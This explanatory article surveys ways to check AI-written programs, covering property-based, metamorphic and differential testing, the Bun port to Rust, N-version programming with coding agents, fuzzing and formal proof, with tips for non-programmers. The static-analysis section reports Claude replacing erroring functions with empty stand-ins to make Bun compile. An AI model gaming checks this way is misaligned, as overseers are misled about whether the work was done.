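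These accounts show that such habits exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers included only sources that described behaviour such as using code as is or doing little testing, and excluded accounts of experienced developers who kept critical control. The survey is better evidence of frequency, though it relies on self-reports.

### Seven minutes to build, a day to test

The school-trip app is the most favourable case for the non-programmer, and checking it still took a lot of work. According to the *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, the teacher who specified it was skilled at using Microsoft Access, a database program. Her description was more than a page long and included rules such as a class size of 10 to 27 pupils. Her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements to reduce the risk of serious bugs.

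Google's tool built the app in about seven minutes, with a polished menu and believable sample data. The two authors then spent more than 24 hours testing it. The computer scientist examined the database design, and the teacher tested how the app behaved.

They found many things that worked, including rules that prevented duplicate pupils and offered only eligible children when a class was enrolling. They also found faults that a quick trial would have missed:

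- The calendar for entering a pupil's date of birth refused dates before 2013, but the app accepted the same dates, and dates in the future, if someone typed them in.
- The app didn't update a pupil's age after a change to the date of birth.
- A list of pupils who hadn't paid for their trips also included pupils who had.
- In two tables of totals, the headings were one column out of line with the figures.
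- It was possible to move a trip to the year 2030, or to the year 1.

Users can notice any of these problems without knowing how to code, but they have to know the rules of the task and try to break them. Someone who entered every date with the calendar would have concluded that the app enforced the age rule. Misaligned headings are easy to see only for someone who opens that table and knows roughly what the numbers should be.

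The case study's introduction says the teacher corrected the app's bugs, but the conclusion says the authors were still collecting the faults and planned to submit them to the tool. The app was therefore less finished than the introduction suggests. The authors also report no attempt to break into it, although a real version would hold children's names and dates of birth.

One paper claims to have proved that almost anybody can vibe code successfully, but the teacher in its case had an expert co-author. The case also doesn't show how many faults the two missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

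### Counting what non-programmers accept

Researchers could measure how often non-programmers accept faulty programs by giving them a mixture of correct programs and programs with planted faults. The participants would run each program for as long as they liked, then say whether they would use it. The share of faulty programs they approved would be their false acceptance rate, and the share of correct programs they rejected would be their false rejection rate. If the judgements were independent, about a hundred judgements of faulty programs would be enough to estimate the false acceptance rate to within ten percentage points.

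Existing studies have used parts of that design. Virk and Liu used non-programmers and known flaws, but their participants did not run any code. They also describe an earlier study by Feldman and Anderson of how non-expert programmers write requests and edit code, but in that study the researchers, not the participants, did the evaluating. Fawzy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no study had directly measured how the gap between users' confidence and the quality of their code varies with experience.

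The ten students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who could program, ran the programs and accepted up to 48% of the wrong ones. Non-programmers couldn't check the code by reading it, but they may know their task far better than the students knew their programming puzzles. A teacher trying out a program on a list of her own pupils could therefore accept a much smaller share of wrong programs, and a manager reading a sales forecast could accept a much larger share.

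## Checks that show more than a set of example tests

Someone testing a program by hand has to choose every input and know every right answer, so most people stop after a handful of tests. Other checks remove one or both of these burdens. Each misses different kinds of errors, so programmers who need high reliability combine several.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a person states a property, which is a rule that should hold for every input, such as "the total never goes down when somebody buys another ticket". A tool then generates hundreds or thousands of inputs, checks the rule on each, and reports an input that breaks it, if it finds one. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced QuickCheck, the best-known early tool of this kind, in 2000 for the programming language Haskell.

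Suppose an assistant writes this function to put a list in order:

```
def sort_list(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Suppose a sorting function first converts its input list to a set. This removes repeats, so 5, 5, 2 comes back as 2, 5. A tester might check that no item in the result is smaller than the one before it. The function always passes this check, so even a million generated lists wouldn't reveal the fault. A function that always returned an empty list would pass too. Both would fail if the tester also checked that the result contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

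| Input | Result | In order? | Same items as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 5, 2 | 2, 5 | Yes | No |

The range of the generated inputs also matters. If the tool makes lists of five whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, only about 1% of them contain a repeat, and a hundred lists would miss the fault 37% of the time. If it picks numbers from 0 to 9, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and four lists would miss the fault less than 1% of the time.

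For whole numbers, the two properties together allow only one right answer for each input. Most programs have no such complete set of rules, so a program can pass and still contain mistakes that break none of the stated ones. Someone who can't read code can still state properties, because they are facts about the task. An assistant has to turn them into a test, and the user can't easily tell whether it did so correctly. But if the tool reports a failing input, the user can try it by hand.

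### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares the results of related runs. The tester only needs to know how the answers should relate to each other, not the right answer to any of them. This helps with programs such as pension calculators, whose users have nothing to compare the result with.

Suppose an assistant writes a program that projects a pension from a starting balance, a yearly contribution, a growth rate and a number of years. Starting from zero and contributing 1,000 dollars at the end of each year for 30 years, with 5% annual growth, should produce about 66,400 dollars. The program applies growth to the contributions but not to earlier growth, so it shows 51,750 dollars, which looks just as plausible.

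Doubling the contribution should double the result, and it does, from 51,750 to 103,500 dollars. Splitting the 30 years into ten and then twenty should not change the result. But the program gives 12,250 dollars after ten years and, with that as the starting balance, 54,000 dollars after twenty more, which doesn't match the 51,750 dollars it gave for all 30 years at once. The user now knows that something is wrong, without knowing the right figure.

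A pass rules out only the faults that would break the chosen relation. A program that calculated growth correctly but used 4% whatever rate the user entered would pass both comparisons. The user could catch this fault by changing the rate and seeing the same result. To run these checks, the user needs some idea of how the answers should change but doesn't need to read code.

### Comparison with an existing program

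Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and lists every difference in their outputs. EvalPlus did this by taking its expected answers from reference programs. A user who replaces a spreadsheet with an app can do the same by entering last year's figures in both. The comparison finds any differences on the inputs tried, but it can't reveal a mistake that both programs share. A difference can also mean that the old program was wrong and the new one is right, so somebody has to decide which result to believe.

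#### The Bun port

One of the largest published examples is a port, a translation of a program into another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from 535,496 lines of the language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, so he had an interest in the project's success.

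Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could use the same suite for both versions. On one of the Linux systems, it contained 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version in May, after 11 days of work, once every test passed on every type of computer Bun supports. He also checked that none had been skipped.

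Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner gives an example of a fault they caught in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code handed a block of memory to a library that would need it slightly later, but Rust released the memory immediately. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again.

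Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the Zig code did a necessary step inside a check that always runs, but Rust's equivalent check runs only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. Release builds skipped the step, which broke live page updates in some projects. Another regression came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached that limit.

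The 19 regressions, all since fixed, are only those that people had found by July. By then the new version was already in wide use inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that can be reproduced in the old one, so matching the old program exactly would have preserved them. Few personal apps have an old version to compare with, let alone 60,000 tests.

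### Several independently written programs

A user who has no existing program to compare against can have several written separately and compare their outputs, much as engineers take a vote among several versions of critical software. If two programs were each wrong on one input in a thousand and failed independently, both would be wrong on only one input in a million, so agreement between them would be very strong evidence that they were correct.

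The classic evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch a defensive missile. Each program passed 200 random acceptance tests before the main experiment, which used a carefully checked reference program to determine the right answers.

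Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but their failures coincided about ten times as often as they would have if they were independent. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of the method also criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson disputed the criticism in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

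*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Combining five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages gave 69 attempts. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
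| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The 126 is calculated from the published failure rates. More of the AI programs had no failures, but those that did fail still tended to fail together, even when different companies' models had written them in different languages.

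The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which is part of the specification. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

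Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 across every possible trio of the 48 programs. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 programs failed on the same 419 or so inputs. In that case, the 31% of trios with at least two of those programs would also fail on those inputs. Another 68% of trios had no failures.

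Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern over a wider range of tasks. They used twelve models, five programming languages and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

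If two programs give different answers for the same input, and the specification allows only one answer, at least one of the programs is wrong. A user can make this comparison without reading any code, by asking two companies' assistants for the same calculator and entering the same figures in both. Agreement is less informative, because if both calculators show 72 dollars for eight theatre tickets, both may be based on the same misreading of the request.

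### Agents that look for what a test suite misses

An AI agent can also look for inputs that a test suite misses. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tested this in August on 41 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Codeforces publishes a few sample tests for each problem but not the full suites it uses for judging. The problems dated from March to June 2026, after the agent's training data ended in January, so the agent couldn't have memorised them.

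Several AI models made 1,964 attempts at programming problems, and 596 of the programs compiled and passed all the sample tests. At least 63 of those (10.6%) were wrong. An agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, received each problem and one correct human solution, and produced up to 50 test inputs per problem. The expected answers came from three human solutions that Codeforces had accepted. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 95.2% of the 63 wrong programs, and the best of five other methods caught 80.9%.

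The agent's 95.2% is a share of the 63 wrong programs that at least one method caught, so it can be used to compare the methods but not to tell how many faults the agent missed. With only 20 inputs per problem, the agent's lead over the best other method was too small to be statistically reliable.

Being able to run code may explain part of the agent's advantage. In a separate comparison on 19 of the problems, Xie and colleagues found that the same model caught 90.3% of the wrong programs as an agent that could run code and revise its inputs, and 66.5% when it had to write all its inputs in one reply.

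They also audited AtCoder, another contest site, whose official test suites were available. One agent's tests showed that 589 (2.9%) of 20,375 human-written programs accepted by AtCoder were wrong. Five agents together exposed 906. The official tests were still more reliable overall, because they rejected 1,136 wrong programs that the first agent's tests missed.

These counts come after heavy filtering. The researchers withdrew 125 of that agent's findings because a larger vote among accepted programs showed that the expected answer was probably wrong. Across all five agents, they dropped another 1,094 because every input that exposed the supposed fault broke the problem's rules. In the Codeforces part of the study, AI programs also shared a wrong answer on 15 inputs and outvoted the correct one from the human solutions.

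A user with a new request has no accepted solutions to supply the correct outputs. An agent that has only a specification finds fewer faults; the best model in TestSuiteBench caught just over half. The agent can still propose difficult inputs, and the user can judge the results.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on generated inputs, often malformed, and records any that make it crash, freeze or misuse memory. The tester doesn't have to supply a rule or a right answer. Some fuzzers also measure coverage, keeping each input that reaches new lines of code and altering it to make more inputs.

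Bun's developers fuzz every part of the program that reads a file format or a programming language. According to Sumner, by July 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes in code that had already passed the full test suite. The developers also run the tests with a tool that detects memory errors, because many such errors produce no visible failure.

A clean fuzzing result makes crashes from strange inputs less likely, but it is almost no evidence that the program's answers are right. The tip calculator that always adds 15% doesn't crash, and neither does a booking site that shows one guest another guest's details. Someone who can't read code can ask an assistant to set up a fuzzer and then try the reported inputs. They can also do a little fuzzing by hand, pasting very long text or a row of symbols into every box.

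### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and warns about particular lines. It can find faults in lines that no test has reached, such as a misspelt name in the part of the tip calculator that handles zero people. It could also flag the charity dinner's sign-up page, because the code joins a visitor's text to a database command. It won't detect that a leap-year function lacks the rule for century years, because nothing in the code looks wrong unless you know that rule.

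Some compilers, which translate code into a form the computer can run, make strong checks of this kind. Rust's compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, a frequent cause of crashes in the old version of Bun. A program that compiles is free of that fault on every input, except where programmers mark code as "unsafe", which switches off some checks. About 4% of the new Bun's code is marked this way.

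An assistant can also remove an analyser's warnings without fixing the problem. When Sumner told Claude to get every part of Bun to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He had to instruct the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds. The list of warnings is more useful to a programmer, because someone who can't read code can run an analyser and count the warnings but can't easily tell a false alarm from a serious flaw, or a repair from a stand-in.

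### Formal proof

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. Someone writes the specification in a precise logical language, and a person or a tool constructs the proof. A program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects each step. A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, such as the 2^54 multiplications in Dijkstra's example.

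The proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, the function that drops repeats has a valid proof. The proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the program, including the network, the operating system and the proof checker.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well such assumptions hold. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that coordinate data across several computers, and found 16. All three systems had machine-checked proofs.

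| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Tools that check the proof or build the program | 3 |
| Proven protocols | 0 |

Verdi, for example, assumed that a user's request would always arrive in one piece. Networks often deliver data in parts, and the server crashed when that happened. Verdi also had an injection flaw much like the one on the sign-up page. A user could hide a second command inside a request, and later users received the wrong data. Two bugs in IronFleet's proof-checking setup could make it accept incorrect programs.

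The proofs were still valuable. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the bug records of mature unverified systems, but none in the three verified prototypes. The faulty connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines, so testers had little code to examine. The researchers built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. With only three research prototypes, the study can't show how often verified software fails.

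An assistant can write a proof along with a program, and nobody has to trust the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The specification is harder to check, especially if the assistant wrote it too. Even expert reviewers gave a high rating to the faulty GPT-4 specification that Lahiri describes. A user who can't read formal logic would need a translation into plain sentences, and the translation could be wrong. For most personal apps, proof is mainly useful in the ready-made components they rely on.

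### What a user can do without reading code

The theatre club treasurer's assistant wrote a function that discounted the whole order instead of only the tickets after the fifth. The treasurer could find that mistake in several ways without reading the function.

The simplest check uses cases with known answers. If the same prices and discounts applied last season, she can use that season's bookings instead of working out prices herself, because they contain both the orders and the correct charges. She should leave a few of them out of her request and use those to check the result.

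Boundary inputs are the values on either side of a change in the rules, along with empty, very small and very large ones. For the ticket function, these are 0, 1, 5 and 6 tickets, and perhaps 1,000. The function is right for five tickets, but for six it charges 54 dollars instead of 59. On a form, useful tests include leaving a box blank, entering the name O'Brien, typing a date by hand and pressing the same button twice. If the app has accounts, she can log in to one and try to open a page that belongs to another.

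To find properties to test, she can ask the assistant to list in plain words what should always be true of the prices, then correct the list herself. "The total never goes down when somebody buys another ticket" is true but doesn't catch the mistake. "Every ticket adds at least 90% of the full price" catches it, because the sixth ticket adds only 4 dollars. She can then paste the corrected list into a new conversation and ask for a test that tries thousands of orders and reports the first one that breaks a rule. To check the test, she can have the assistant put an obvious mistake in a copy of the program and make sure the test fails. This is a small version of what a mutation score measures.

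Some programs also need review by an expert, particularly if they handle payments, store other people's personal details or accept input from strangers. The expert should know security, since Mousavi and colleagues found that professional developers miss security flaws too. The treasurer's known cases and list of properties would show the expert what the program is supposed to do, which the code alone can't. If she can't get a review, she can reduce the potential harm by keeping the app on her own computer and letting an established service handle the payments.
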